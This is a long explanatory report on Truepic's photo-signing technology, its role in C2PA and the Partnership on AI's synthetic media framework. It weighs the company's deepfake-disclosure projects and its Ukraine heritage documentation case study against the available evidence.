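# Truepic and the Partnership on AI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media

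## How Truepic signs a photograph, and its part in founding C2PA, 2016 to 2023

Truepic is a software company in San Diego, California. Its products sign photographs and videos so that viewers can check where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. In September 2023 Truepic joined the Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media, a set of voluntary recommendations from the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit whose members come from industry, academia, civil society and the media. Synthetic media are images, video or audio generated or modified by technical means, commonly AI, and are often realistic enough to pass as real. Truepic had spent most of the previous seven years working on photographs taken with cameras. It had also helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open technical standard for recording a media file's provenance,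 meaning its origin and editing history.

### Recording origins instead of detecting fakes

Craig Stack founded the company in 2016, according to Truepic (2023), though Tech Brew's *Anti-deepfake company Truepic authenticates images, rather than detecting fakes* (2021) gives the year as 2015. Stack had mostly commercial problems in mind. In Xconomy's *Fake Photo Blocker*, a report on the 2017 launch, he mentioned dating profiles with photos decades out of date, fake pictures of Super Bowl tickets on Craigslist and misrepresented homes on Airbnb, along with doctored images from the 2016 US presidential campaign. Truepic's first app immediately sent each photo to the company's server, which kept a copy and assigned a six-digit code. The code appeared on the image with a web address so that viewers could compare the image with the stored copy. Consumers could download the app, while insurers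 and other businesses paid for subscriptions.

By 2018, convincing AI fakes had given the idea a wider use. In MIT Technology Review's *Deepfake-busting apps can spot even a single pixel out of place* (2018), Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College and a consultant to Truepic, described two ways to verify a picture. An examiner can study a finished image for impossible shadows or traces of repeated compression. Or software can check the image as it is captured, testing whether the phone's coordinates, time zone, altitude and nearby Wi-Fi networks agree, and whether the light comes from a three-dimensional scene or a flat picture. Farid thought the second method more promising for the two billion photos that people uploaded each day. But photographers had to give up their usual camera app, and everyone had to trust the company behind the new one.

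Truepic turned the preference into a slogan, "Don't detect what's fake. Prove what's real." The argument is that a record made at capture does not depend on how good forgeries become, while detection has to keep up with every new method. But such a record doesn't help with the enormous number of pictures that nobody signed. Truepic also pursued detection, buying Farid's forensics firm, Fourandsix, and announcing a product for spotting fraud in existing photos.

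### The founding of C2PA

Under its early system, Truepic could vouch only for photos in its own archive, and viewers had to go to Truepic to check them. The makers of cameras, editing programs and websites needed a common format to keep provenance attached to a picture as it moved from one to the next. Truepic and Adobe tested this in autumn 2020 with the photojournalist Sara Naomi Lewkowicz, who took pictures in New York on a prototype phone with Truepic's software and then edited them in a version of Photoshop that recorded the changes.

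Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA on 22 February 2021. At the launch, C2PA (2021) said it would write specifications for what information image, video, audio and document files should carry, how to store that information and how to identify tampering. Truepic's chief executive, Jeffrey McGregor, called provenance "the only viable, scalable long-term solution" to distrust of online media.

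People often confuse C2PA with the older Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), which Adobe leads. The CAI promotes adoption, builds prototypes and educates users, while C2PA writes the technical standard. C2PA also took over the technical work of Project Origin, a Microsoft and BBC effort focused on news. Truepic contributed to the CAI too, and it had financial ties to its C2PA co-founders Microsoft and Adobe. Microsoft's venture fund, M12, led a $26 million investment in Truepic in September 2021, and Truepic's *About us* lists Adobe among the investors. Praise for Truepic from either company is therefore not independent evidence.

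C2PA released a draft specification in September 2021 and the first full version in January 2022. That month Truepic (2022) launched Lens, a software development kit, which is a package of code that other companies build into their iPhone and Android apps. An insurer, for instance, could add a Lens camera to its claims app, and every photo taken with it would carry a record in the C2PA format.

### Signing one photograph

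Truepic publishes the full data of a demonstration photo taken with an iPhone 12 Pro Max on 31 May 2022, near a sign for the High Falls historic district in Rochester, New York.

Before anyone takes a photograph, Lens generates a pair of keys on the phone. The private key makes signatures and never leaves the device. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but not to make new ones. The phone sends the public key to Truepic's certificate authority, a body that issues digital certificates that identify signers. The authority checks whether the phone is in a trustworthy state and, if so, returns a certificate for that key. In the example, the certificate was valid for 24 hours, starting at 14:56 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

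The photographer took the picture at 16:27:46. Lens recorded the time, the phone's make and model, and the latitude and longitude, with a stated accuracy of 4.7 metres. It also saved a thumbnail. C2PA calls each such statement about a file an assertion.

Lens then computed a SHA-256 hash of the image, a fingerprint of its data that is 256 bits long whatever the size of the input. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The calculation skips the first 48,737 bytes of the file, which hold the provenance record, because a record cannot contain a hash of itself.

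The next step is the claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each. If H is the hash function, the image's hash is h = H(image). One assertion, a, contains h. The claim, c, contains H(a) and the hashes of the other assertions. Signing the claim with the private key, k, produces the signature s = Sign(k, c). The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest. C2PA's public name for such records is Content Credentials.

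Lens then gets a trusted timestamp from a time-stamping authority, a service that confirms with its own signature that the record existed at a given moment. In the example, that moment was 16:27:48, two seconds after capture. The certificate expired the next day, but the timestamp lets a checker establish years later that the phone signed while the certificate was still valid. Finally, Lens embeds the manifest in an ordinary JPEG, which opens in any image viewer.

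The guarantees are weaker when a phone is offline. Truepic's *Lens Documentation* explains that the phone then signs with a second certificate, valid for up to six months, and leaves the timestamp empty. The capture time depends on the phone's own record, and the certificate narrows it only to a window of months. A technical paper from C2PA (2025) adds that a manifest without a timestamp becomes invalid once its certificate expires, unless someone adds a timestamp before then.

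To check a file, a tool recomputes the hashes and compares them with the recorded ones, uses the public key to verify the signature, and follows the certificate up to the authority that issued it. It then looks for that authority on a trust list, which names the certificate authorities the tool accepts. *Enum ValidationState* on docs.rs gives the open-source C2PA library's three possible results as Invalid, Valid and Trusted. A Valid file has passed the integrity checks, and a Trusted file also has a certificate that leads to a recognised authority. The distinction matters because anyone can make a certificate and sign a file with it.

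### Three tests of the signature

Truepic's demonstration photo has a certificate from a test authority. If an app took the same picture and signed it with a live certificate from an authority on the checker's list, the checker would label the untouched file Trusted.

If someone alters one pixel of the photo in an ordinary editor and reattaches the old manifest, the recomputed hash no longer matches the recorded one, and the checker returns Invalid. A forger could replace the recorded hash too, but then the assertion would not match the claim, and correcting the claim would break the signature. The forger could sign everything again with another key, but without a certificate from a listed authority, the checker would return Valid at best.

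A mismatch shows that the photo has changed, but not which pixel changed or whether the change was important. Saving the photo at a lower quality breaks the match, just as swapping a face does. People who edit a photo honestly therefore need software that supports the standard. The software records the edits in a new manifest, signs it and keeps the earlier manifest as part of the file's history.

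A manifest is metadata, information stored alongside the picture, so anyone can remove it, often unintentionally. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 review by a US research group, notes that social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads. The picture may look exactly the same afterwards, but a checker can report only that it has no credentials, which doesn't show whether it is genuine or a deepfake.

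Organisations disagree somewhat about how suspicious people should be of media without a provenance record. The US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts advise against automatically trusting such media less, since people may withhold provenance for privacy or lack the equipment to record it (NSA, 2025). C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials is "Maybe", and it adds that nobody should judge a file on this alone. The World Privacy Forum is more worried, because the system treats a broken chain of provenance as a warning sign and so could penalise people whose tools do not support it. A partial remedy is to store a copy of the manifest elsewhere and find it again through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image's visible content. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* recommends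 combining these methods with metadata because none is durable enough by itself.

If someone displays an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photographs it with the Lens app, every cryptographic check succeeds and the result is Trusted. The checks succeed because the sensor did record those pixels, the phone did sign them, and nobody has altered the file since.

As a separate defence against this trick, Truepic's servers can analyse a photo for signs of a recapture, meaning a picture of a picture, and score it from 0 to 1. They flag a photo that scores above 0.5, and issue a milder warning when a screen merely appears somewhere in the frame. The Rochester photo scored 0. The detector can be wrong, however, and its verdict is listed separately from the signature check in the results. Someone who runs only a standard C2PA checker on the file would see the valid signature but no recapture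 warning.

Even a perfect recapture test would not detect a staged scene, a misleading angle or a false caption. A valid signature establishes that the holder of a particular key signed the content and the accompanying statements, and that neither has changed since. The accuracy of those statements depends on the signer. The World Privacy Forum describes a media company that announced a "verified" video with Content Credentials and later had to issue a correction because a social media user had misleadingly edited older, unrelated footage into the video.

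The signing device can also fail. In 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon revoked the certificates, but the available checking tools did not look for revocations by default, so they kept accepting the signatures.

### What Truepic adds to the standard

The C2PA specification sets out what a manifest must contain and how to verify it. It leaves the design of cameras and apps to their makers, so two equally valid manifests can rest on very different precautions. Most of what Truepic sells is these precautions. According to Truepic's *Ensure authenticity from the moment of capture*, Lens replaces the phone's usual camera within the app, so that other software has less chance to insert a prepared image. Lens requires attestation, evidence from the device that its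 system is intact, before any capture. It keeps keys in the phone's protected hardware and changes the key and certificate daily, which limits the damage from a stolen key and makes it harder to link one person's photos. Truepic and the chipmaker Qualcomm also developed a version that handles the image in parts of the processor isolated from the operating system.

These are Truepic's descriptions of its own product, and outsiders have limited means of testing them. Lens is proprietary, and Truepic supplies it only in compiled form. Anyone can inspect the manifest Lens produces, but not the source code that generates it.

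Before Truepic ran its own certificate authority, its system processed every image on the company's servers and wrote the image's hash to the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is hard to rewrite. Jason Slack, Truepic's director of engineering, called this a bottleneck in a case study by Keyfactor (2023), which supplied the replacement software. Signing photos on the phone removed the bottleneck but required a vast number of certificates. Slack explained that Truepic was handling hundreds of millions of photos and that an outside authority would have charged a fee for each certificate. Running its own authority was much cheaper. Truepic also needed certificates because C2PA had come to require them in its trust model.

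Truepic calls the result the world's first purpose-built C2PA certificate authority. Truepic's later *The only way for scaled enterprises to get C2PA certificates* advertises the "first and only" such authority commercially available to enterprises. The public Verify tool for Content Credentials showed an alert when it did not recognise a file's certificate authority. The selling point was that customers who signed with Truepic's certificates avoided this alert. Truepic was offering these certificates before C2PA opened its official certification programme in 2025.

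It also concentrated a good deal of trust in Truepic. For a photo from a Lens app, the company wrote the camera software, vetted the phone, issued the certificate and ran the time-stamping service, and a checker's "Trusted" result depended on all four.

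## What Truepic agreed to in September 2023, and its work with synthetic media

The signing method Truepic developed for cameras also works for computer-generated pictures. A studio or an AI company can sign its output with a manifest that lists an AI model as the origin, which marks the picture as synthetic. This kind of marking is central to PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media (the Framework).

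### The Framework

PAI launched the Framework on 27 February 2023, after drafting it for about a year with more than 50 organisations. Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media* names ten launch partners: Adobe, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, the human rights group WITNESS, and the synthetic media startups D-ID, Respeecher and Synthesia. PAI had final say over the text and deliberately limited policymakers' role in writing it.

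Partnership on AI's original *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) has 20 numbered recommendations. Three apply to everyone, and the others are for three groups. Builders make the tools and infrastructure, and include startups, academic researchers and app stores. Creators, from large studios to hobbyists, produce synthetic media. Distributors and publishers include newsrooms, which choose what they run, and social media platforms, which mostly carry other people's material. One organisation can belong to several groups.

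The recommendations are based on consent, disclosure and transparency. Creators should explain how they obtained informed consent from people who appear in manipulated content, except in reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive work. Builders should be open about what their tools can and cannot do. PAI does not treat any technique as harmful in itself. Making a real person appear to say something they never said can serve satire or fraud, and PAI intends the recommendations to encourage uses like satire and limit uses like fraud.

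PAI distinguishes between direct and indirect disclosure. Viewers or listeners can perceive direct disclosure, and PAI's examples are content labels, context notes, watermarking and disclaimers. Indirect disclosure is embedded, and PAI's examples include cryptographic provenance "such as the C2PA standard", traceable elements in training data and outputs, file metadata, pixel composition, and a disclosure statement in a single frame of a video. A signed manifest is therefore indirect disclosure, and becomes direct only when a website or video player shows its contents to the audience.

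Organisations that formally join are called supporters. They take part in a community of practice and contribute a yearly case example or analysis of how the Framework applies to their technology or products. PAI also expected them to attend one or two meetings in 2023. PAI does not audit or certify anyone. The web edition of Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* advises readers to think of the document "like a constitution, not a set of laws". Supporters do not have to meet a minimum number of recommendations and face no penalty for ignoring them.

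The yearly duty was lighter in practice than it sounds. PAI's website lists one case study from each of 18 supporters, in two groups that began to appear in March and November 2024. PAI also said it would revise the Framework every year, but the web edition that lists those case studies has the same 20 recommendations as the original.

### Truepic's announcement

Truepic joined on 26 September 2023 alongside the child safety non-profit Thorn, the technology non-profit Meedan, the digital democracy non-profit Code for Africa and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Meta, Microsoft and Google had joined earlier that year, and the five newcomers brought the total to 18.

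In Truepic's (2023) announcement, its chief executive, Jeffrey McGregor, called joining "a natural progression of our work on authenticity and disclosure". He argued that secure provenance was the best way to make online media transparent, and expected the Framework to guide the ethical use of generative AI. Claire Leibowicz, head of AI and media integrity at Partnership on AI (PAI), welcomed Truepic for its focus on technology that discloses how people create and edit content. In *PAI Welcomes Diverse Cohort of Partners to Synthetic Media Framework*, she said the field needed the views of civil society, academics and startups, and Truepic was the only company among the five partners.

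The announcement included no targets or deadlines. Truepic said it would "continue to pioneer projects" in disclosure for synthetic media, and cited two earlier projects as evidence of its commitment.

### The recommendations for builders

Recommendations 4 to 9 are for builders, the group closest to Truepic's business. Truepic already met recommendation 5, to provide ways for creators and distributors to disclose synthetic media. It offered software that signs a file and a display that shows the signed record in a panel.

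Recommendation 6 is to make best efforts to include indirect disclosure when training models and producing synthetic media. Truepic had the signing technology but needed the makers of AI generators to use it. Truepic's *Learning Center* describes a demonstration in which the company worked with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the watermarking firm Steg.AI to sign images as open-source models generated them.

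Truepic's record on recommendation 4, openness about capabilities, limitations and risks, is mixed. Its technical documentation explains, for instance, that signatures made offline carry weaker guarantees. But *What happens if real is actually fake?*, a Truepic page about a signed deepfake, tells readers that they "can now know with 100% certainty" that the video is AI-generated, when the signature proves only that the signer said it was. Mounir Ibrahim (2026), Truepic's head of public affairs, was more careful in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, writing that authentication "is not a silver bullet".

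Recommendation 8 went beyond what Truepic's product offered. PAI wants builders to work on disclosure that is durable, protects privacy and is open source. The C2PA standard is open, but Lens is proprietary, and platforms often strip its manifests. PAI acknowledges that durable disclosure is an unsolved research problem, so the whole industry shared this gap. The recommendation also covers making synthetic media easier to detect forensically, which is mainly a job for companies that build generators.

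The remaining two recommendations had little to do with signing. Recommendation 7 is for builders to support research into what data about synthetic media they should collect and share. Recommendation 9 is for them to publish a policy on the ethical use of their technology and try to enforce it. Such a policy would matter for Truepic because a valid signature can make a misleading picture more convincing. Truepic's announcement mentioned neither a data-sharing project nor a use policy.

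### A signed deepfake

On 4 April 2023, almost six months before joining, Truepic released a video called "Mirror of Reflection" with the Amsterdam studio Revel.ai and the author Nina Schick. Truepic's *First Digitally Transparent "Deepfake" Video Charts Path to More Authentic Internet* (2023) presents it as the first of its kind. Revel.ai filmed Schick from many angles, trained an AI model on the recordings and generated a lifelike imitation of her. Axios' *A convincing AI-made video that tells on itself* (2023) reported that Schick had given permission. The finished video was signed and timestamped with Truepic's tools.

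The video combined both kinds of disclosure. McGregor demonstrated it to Hendrix, who described it in *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media* (2023). When viewers moved the cursor over an icon in the corner, a panel showed that the video contained AI-generated content, that Revel.ai had made it, and when. The panel appeared only in players that supported C2PA. Truepic supplied code for embedding a suitable player in other websites, but McGregor said that social platforms and other video players had not yet adopted the standard.

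McGregor also explained that the icon would disappear if anyone changed the file. A genuine photograph that loses its credentials has less evidence that it is authentic. The loss is a bigger problem for a deepfake, because it removes the warning and leaves the video looking like any other unlabelled one.

The project produced one video. Truepic published no data on whether viewers noticed the icon, opened the panel or understood it. It later publicised the project's nomination for a Webby, an internet award, for best use of AI in video.

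### Deepfakes for MIT researchers

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab made fake speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump to test how well people could spot deepfakes. Somebody might have passed the videos off as real, so the researchers had reason to sign them. According to Truepic's *Enabling ethical AI research through provenance disclosure*, the company helped sign more than 30 videos, and the researchers used the credentials when they told participants which videos were fake. In its newsletter, Truepic called this the first use of C2PA to debrief participants in a deepfake study.

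Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) write in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* that they worked with Truepic to attach signed metadata marking their deepfake videos as AI-generated, and that they put the signed versions on a public website for fact-checkers and others to consult. They also avoided inflammatory scripts, published transcripts of the fake speeches and shared their most realistic deepfakes only on request.

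The study consisted of five preregistered experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. In one experiment, people correctly identified 86% of the real presidential speeches and 83% of the deepfakes voiced by an actor, but only 72% of those with a computer-generated voice. In another, the researchers asked participants what came to mind, without mentioning authenticity. Participants expressed suspicion in 32% of responses to deepfake videos with sound, compared with 6% for real ones.

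These results suggest that labels could help, since people missed many fakes, especially when nobody had asked them to look for any. But Groh and colleagues did not compare labelled videos with unlabelled ones, so their study does not measure the effect of Content Credentials.

### Checking candidates' identities

Truepic helps Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, guard against people impersonating candidates, with or without AI. Candidates for US office can fill in a questionnaire for their Ballotpedia profiles, and an impostor could try to answer in their name. Ballotpedia therefore asks candidates to photograph their identification with Truepic Vision, a platform that checks whether a picture is original and unedited. Ballotpedia's staff review the photos before publishing the answers.

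Truepic (2024) announced in June 2024 that it and Ballotpedia had verified more than 8,000 candidates since 2020. The project was much larger than the other two and was in regular use. But Truepic did not report in the announcement how many impostors the checks had caught or how many candidates had failed them, so their effect on impersonation is unknown. A genuine photo can also show a forged identity card, which Ballotpedia's staff would have to spot.

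Ballotpedia (2020) announced the project in May 2020, before C2PA existed and almost three years before the Framework, so the project is little evidence of the Framework's influence. Truepic provided access to Vision through a grant, and verification was optional for candidates.

### Commercial interest and voluntary norms

Joining the Framework probably required Truepic to change very little. All three projects had started before it joined, and it was already selling a form of disclosure that PAI recommends. PAI gives C2PA as an example in four of the 20 recommendations. In one of them, PAI encourages newsrooms to develop provenance systems for both synthetic and other media, and Truepic sells the technology for such systems.

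Truepic also had a lot to gain if signing became normal. McGregor told Hendrix that everything generated on the internet should be signed and that a certificate would cost "fractions and fractions of a penny", a price at which a business needs enormous volume. The main reporting duty also gave Truepic useful publicity. When PAI published Truepic's case study, about photographs of damaged heritage sites in Ukraine, Ibrahim said in a statement released by the Partnership on AI (2024) that taking part "allowed us to showcase" the benefits of C2PA technology.

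In June 2023, MediaPost's *Meta, Microsoft Join AI Media Standards Group* observed that technology companies stood to benefit from voluntary guidelines that left room for innovation while governments were considering regulation.

The recommendations can be right even if they serve a commercial motive, and voluntary norms can arrive sooner than laws. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, Leibowicz said that PAI began this work in 2019, when policymakers were paying less attention, and that the Framework was never a substitute for regulation. Leibowicz also said that Meta, Google and OpenAI had drawn on the Framework in developing their policies, but this is PAI's account of its own influence, published by an initiative Truepic belongs to.

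The published case studies are better evidence for the voluntary approach, because some of them revealed problems that a simple pledge would not have. Meta described complaints from creators whose work was labeled "made with AI" after minor edits. Thorn and the Stanford researchers concluded that direct disclosure does little against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, because offenders will not label it. Based on the November 2024 studies, PAI recommended defining more clearly which AI edits matter and advised companies to combine labels with other measures against harm.

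But voluntary disclosure reaches only the people who choose to use it. Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS, a launch supporter, welcomed the Framework in 2023 as a step towards solutions for journalists and human rights defenders. In November 2026, Castellanos and Santos wrote in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that most content still carried no provenance, and that provenance could help only where it was present and preserved. PPC Land (2026) reports that legally binding transparency rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply in August 2026.

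The case studies also depend on supporters to report honestly on themselves. Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) based the recommendations in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* on all 18, which they acknowledged was a "limited sample". They advised organisations to audit themselves and to consider third-party verification for high-stakes uses. Truepic's work on elections and in a war zone would be an obvious candidate for such checks, but joining the Framework did not require them.

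## The case study: photographs of damaged heritage in Ukraine, 2023 to 2024

Truepic's work in Ukraine began as a pilot with Microsoft called Project Providence. Truepic (2023) announced it on 27 March 2023, six months before joining the Framework, and called it the world's first interoperable system for preserving an image's provenance from capture through storage to display. Truepic supplied the camera software, and Microsoft stored the pictures on its Azure cloud platform. Both used the C2PA standard, so other software that supports it could also check the pictures.

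The first users were documenters associated with Anti-Corruption Headquarters, a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation (NGO) founded in 2014. They photographed damage to cultural heritage and national infrastructure in Kyiv and its suburbs, Kharkiv, Chernihiv, Mykolaiv and Sumy. They worked within ENGAGE, a civil society programme that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded and the international non-profit Pact ran. The NGO's chairman, Serhii Mytkalyk, hoped the pictures would help Ukraine pursue reparations and restore what it had lost. Faked images of the war had by then made people unsure which photographs were real, as Ho explains in *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, a 2024 article for Microsoft.

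### From capture to display

Suppose a documenter photographs a shelled museum in Kharkiv. The camera app signs the picture at capture, much as Lens signed the Rochester photograph, and embeds a manifest with the time, date, location and source. So far the disclosure is entirely indirect, because someone who opens the file in an ordinary image viewer sees the damaged museum but no information about where the picture came from.

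The file then goes to Azure. Project Providence's main technical contribution was to keep the manifest and the image together through this stage, where compression or lost metadata could otherwise have made the record useless.

Disclosure becomes direct at the last step, when a web page reads the manifest and shows its contents to the viewer. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, a written statement for senators, Ibrahim (2023) described an icon over the picture that opens the record, like the icon on the Revel.ai deepfake. Microsoft later offered a public web page and a browser extension for checking signed files that people find elsewhere.

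Viewers therefore get no disclosure on a site that drops or ignores the photograph's manifest. The original in the archive still has its record, so a prosecutor who receives that file can check it. This made the system better suited to building an archive of evidence than to convincing people who scroll past a picture on social media.

### The case study and its figures

PAI published Truepic's case study on 19 November 2024, along with others from Meta, Microsoft, Thorn and the Stanford researchers. PAI summarises it in *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery*. The case study is about how indirect disclosure can support direct disclosure to users. According to the summary, Truepic's tools help platforms identify where content comes from so that they can tell their users. Truepic also argued for disclosing the origin of non-synthetic as well as synthetic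 content. It gave the example of Project Providence, which had documented "over 500 attacks in Ukraine" and whose disclosures could support prosecutors.

A year earlier, Ibrahim had told the senators that Anti-Corruption Headquarters had used the platform to document the destruction of over 600 cultural heritage sites. Truepic's *2023 in review* has a third figure, "thousands of images". All three could be right, since one attack can damage several sites and a documenter may take dozens of pictures at each. But none comes with a breakdown by place or date, so outsiders cannot reconcile them.

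Official counts allow a rough check on Truepic's figure of 600. *The struggle to preserve the historical memory of Ukraine*, a 2024 ranking of regions by damage from Anti-Corruption Headquarters, cites a Ministry of Culture total of 1,073 destroyed or damaged heritage sites as of 6 May 2024. If Truepic's figure is right, a single NGO's team had covered the equivalent of more than half of that total by the previous November. The ranking lists 279 damaged sites in Kharkiv region, 75 in Chernihiv, 45 in Mykolaiv, 31 in Kyiv region and 26 in Sumy, which makes 456 in the regions where the project started. The figure of 600 is possible, but only if something explains the difference. The ranking has no separate entry for the city of Kyiv, and the team may have worked in other regions or counted buildings that the authorities do not class as heritage.

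The ranking's totals came from regional administrations. Readers could easily mistake them for counts of Truepic photographs, because the NGO introduces the ranking as a study conducted "using the Truepic app". All 34 damaged sites in Luhansk region, for instance, were in occupied territory or areas of fighting, where Ukrainian documenters could hardly have gone to take photographs. Kherson ranks third, although the ranking gives only the region's total of 145 heritage sites and no count of damaged ones. Three other regions refused to provide data.

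Anti-Corruption Headquarters also runs the Map of Destruction, a separate project funded by the International Renaissance Foundation. The NGO's analysts find photographs of ruined houses, schools and churches and add them by hand with an address and coordinates. The map had 1,500 objects when the NGO presented it publicly, and the NGO expected the photos to serve as evidence in The Hague. These photos did not come from Truepic's camera, so they do not belong in Project Providence's figures.

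The start date is also uncertain. Anti-Corruption Headquarters wrote in its 2024 digest that in May 2024 it launched a project to document heritage sites, with over 30 partner organisations and media outlets and a tool it called the "Capture App". Truepic had announced the first use more than a year earlier. The May launch may have been a new phase of the same work, but the NGO did not mention Truepic or Microsoft in the digest.

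### The photographs as evidence

The most specific claim about legal use came from Ibrahim, who wrote that, according to Anti-Corruption Headquarters, Ukrainian prosecutors had opened at least 10 investigations using the authenticated images. The claim reached the Senate through the company that made the camera, and Ibrahim did not identify any of the investigations. Opening an investigation does little to test the signatures, because no defence lawyer has yet had a chance to challenge them.

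In the digest, Anti-Corruption Headquarters said it sends reports on damaged heritage to law enforcement agencies, including international ones. It described one criminal case that followed a report by the NGO, but the case concerned alleged collaboration in occupied Kherson region, not the heritage photographs.

In June 2026 Ukraine's prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko, reported more than 240 criminal cases over crimes against cultural heritage and 15 named suspects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has damaged or destroyed nearly 2,000 Ukrainian cultural heritage sites* (2026). The 10 investigations may be among those cases, but nothing in the article connects them to Truepic. Shpyrka, who advised the prosecutor general from 2023 to 2025 and helped set up a unit for heritage crimes, lists the kinds of evidence in *Guarding memory in times of war*. They include satellite images,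 social media videos, drone flights and 3D models of destroyed sites. He also praises the help of civil society groups but does not mention Truepic. No court is publicly known to have relied on a Project Providence photograph.

The small number of suspects suggests that authenticating photographs was not the main obstacle. A signed picture of a burned-out church is good evidence of the building's condition on a particular day, but prosecutors also have to establish what hit it, who was responsible and whether the attack was deliberate. After a strike on Kyiv's Dovzhenko film studio in June 2026, for example, investigators collected missile fragments. Many damaged sites are also in occupied territory, where investigators cannot go, so a camera app is of little use to them there.

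Other provenance projects have a clearer legal record. Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI* describes eyeWitness, which embeds metadata and a hash in photos and videos at capture, as the first such tool to prove itself in criminal trials, and the only one at the time. Starling Lab's *Project Dokaz* reports two submissions to the International Criminal Court about the destruction of Ukrainian schools. Its team made them under Article 15 of the court's statute, which lets the prosecutor consider information from outside groups but does not oblige the court to act on it.

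### After the USAID funding

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump suspended US foreign aid. HMH News' *How Ukrainian NGOs Survive After the Closure of USAID* reports that most USAID programmes never resumed, and that on 1 July the agency stopped running aid programmes and passed its functions to the State Department. Ukrinform's *U.S. funding freeze slows investigation into Russian war crimes against Ukraine*, citing Reuters, reports that at least five US-funded war crimes projects lost access to their money and that nearly 40 experts stopped work.

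What became of Project Providence is unclear. It does not appear in those accounts, and ACAPS's *Ukraine* (2025), a review of the aid cuts after one year, found that the status of US assistance programmes in the country was still uncertain. Anti-Corruption Headquarters survived and has since worked on integrity in universities with support from the United Nations Development Programme and Denmark.

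Microsoft later developed the prototype tested in the pilot into its Content Integrity Suite, a set of tools for adding and checking Content Credentials. Truepic provided the suite's capture app. In 2024, Microsoft offered a private preview of the suite to political campaigns, election bodies and journalists.

### The liar's dividend

When Project Providence launched, McGregor said it would protect Ukraine's documentation from accusations of being false, manipulated or deepfaked. McGregor called this threat the "Liar's Dividend", an idea the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney described in 2018. As the public learns how easily AI can fabricate a video, people caught in real footage can more easily dismiss it as fake, so a government could benefit from deepfakes without making any.

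The evidence from court cases is fairly reassuring. Researchers on the TRUE project, described in Just Security, reviewed international and domestic case law and found that parties often challenge footage from personal devices but relatively rarely suggest that AI generated it. Russia came close to doing so in a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought at the European Court of Human Rights. A photograph of a Russian soldier placed his unit near the site of artillery attacks in 2014. There were two versions of the photograph, and only one showed a number on a tank. Russia cited this difference and a faint halo around the soldier as signs that the photograph might be fake. The soldier turned out to have replaced the original on his profile with the version that lacked the number. In November 2022 the court found that Russia's hints fell well short of showing fabrication.

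That photograph was not signed when it was taken. The judges relied on an explanation of where the two versions came from and on the lack of evidence for the accusation. Signed photographs might have settled the question faster, but Russia's objection failed anyway.

In public debate, no judge can require someone who calls a recording fake to provide evidence. WITNESS consulted grassroots groups in Latin America, Africa, the United States and South-East Asia, and found that declining trust in online media was hurting their work on human rights abuses. The groups have to prove that each recording is genuine, while those they accuse can easily call it fake. Truepic's argument is stronger here, but the public benefits only if the credentials reach them.

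### Labels for authentic media

Truepic's *Why labeling authentic media matters* argues more broadly that organisations should label authentic media as well as AI content, so that audiences have a reliable way to confirm what is authentic. Labels on AI content will always have gaps, because some generators have not adopted Content Credentials, users can remove labels from open-source models, and criminals can build models without any. They also miss "cheapfakes", which people make with basic editing or by changing a photo's date or location.

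Some organisations had started to do so. In December 2023 Truepic helped the Chilean news outlet BioBio put Content Credentials on its journalists' photos and videos. LinkedIn was extending its display to authentic images, and YouTube introduced a label for videos captured with a compliant camera. In 2026 Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, adopted Content Credentials using free certificates from another company, SSL.com.

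Most of the Framework's recommendations concern synthetic media. In an interview with the Content Authenticity Initiative, PAI described direct disclosure as telling people "that content has been generated or manipulated with AI", which does not apply to authentic photographs from Kharkiv. Still, labelling AI content and signing authentic photographs are complementary to some extent. If only AI content has labels, people may take unlabelled fakes for real photographs. But the World Privacy Forum's worry that people will distrust unsigned pictures becomes more pressing if cameras sign authentic ones too.

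Andrew Jenks, Microsoft's director of media provenance and the chair of C2PA, told Ho that people "may become more skeptical" of material without provenance information. That would increase demand for Truepic's product, but it could also mean that fewer people believe a villager who films a missile strike with an old phone, which is the harm that the liar's dividend describes.

Ibrahim partly addressed this by arguing that credentials for authentic captures should be optional and that creators should choose what information to include. This choice matters in a war because revealing a precise location can be dangerous. Three Ukrainian regions cited national security when they refused to give Anti-Corruption Headquarters their lists of damaged heritage. Mytkalyk disagreed and said it was unclear what harm the data could do. Even if credentials are optional, though, audiences can still distrust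 creators who opt out.

Google's own case study for PAI, *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, reports a different difficulty. A label stating only whether something "is made or edited with AI" can sometimes make it harder for users to judge trustworthiness. Using AI is separate from misleading people, since someone can clean up an accurate photograph with AI or put a false caption on an untouched one. Google still recommends prominent labels where deceptive content could do serious harm.

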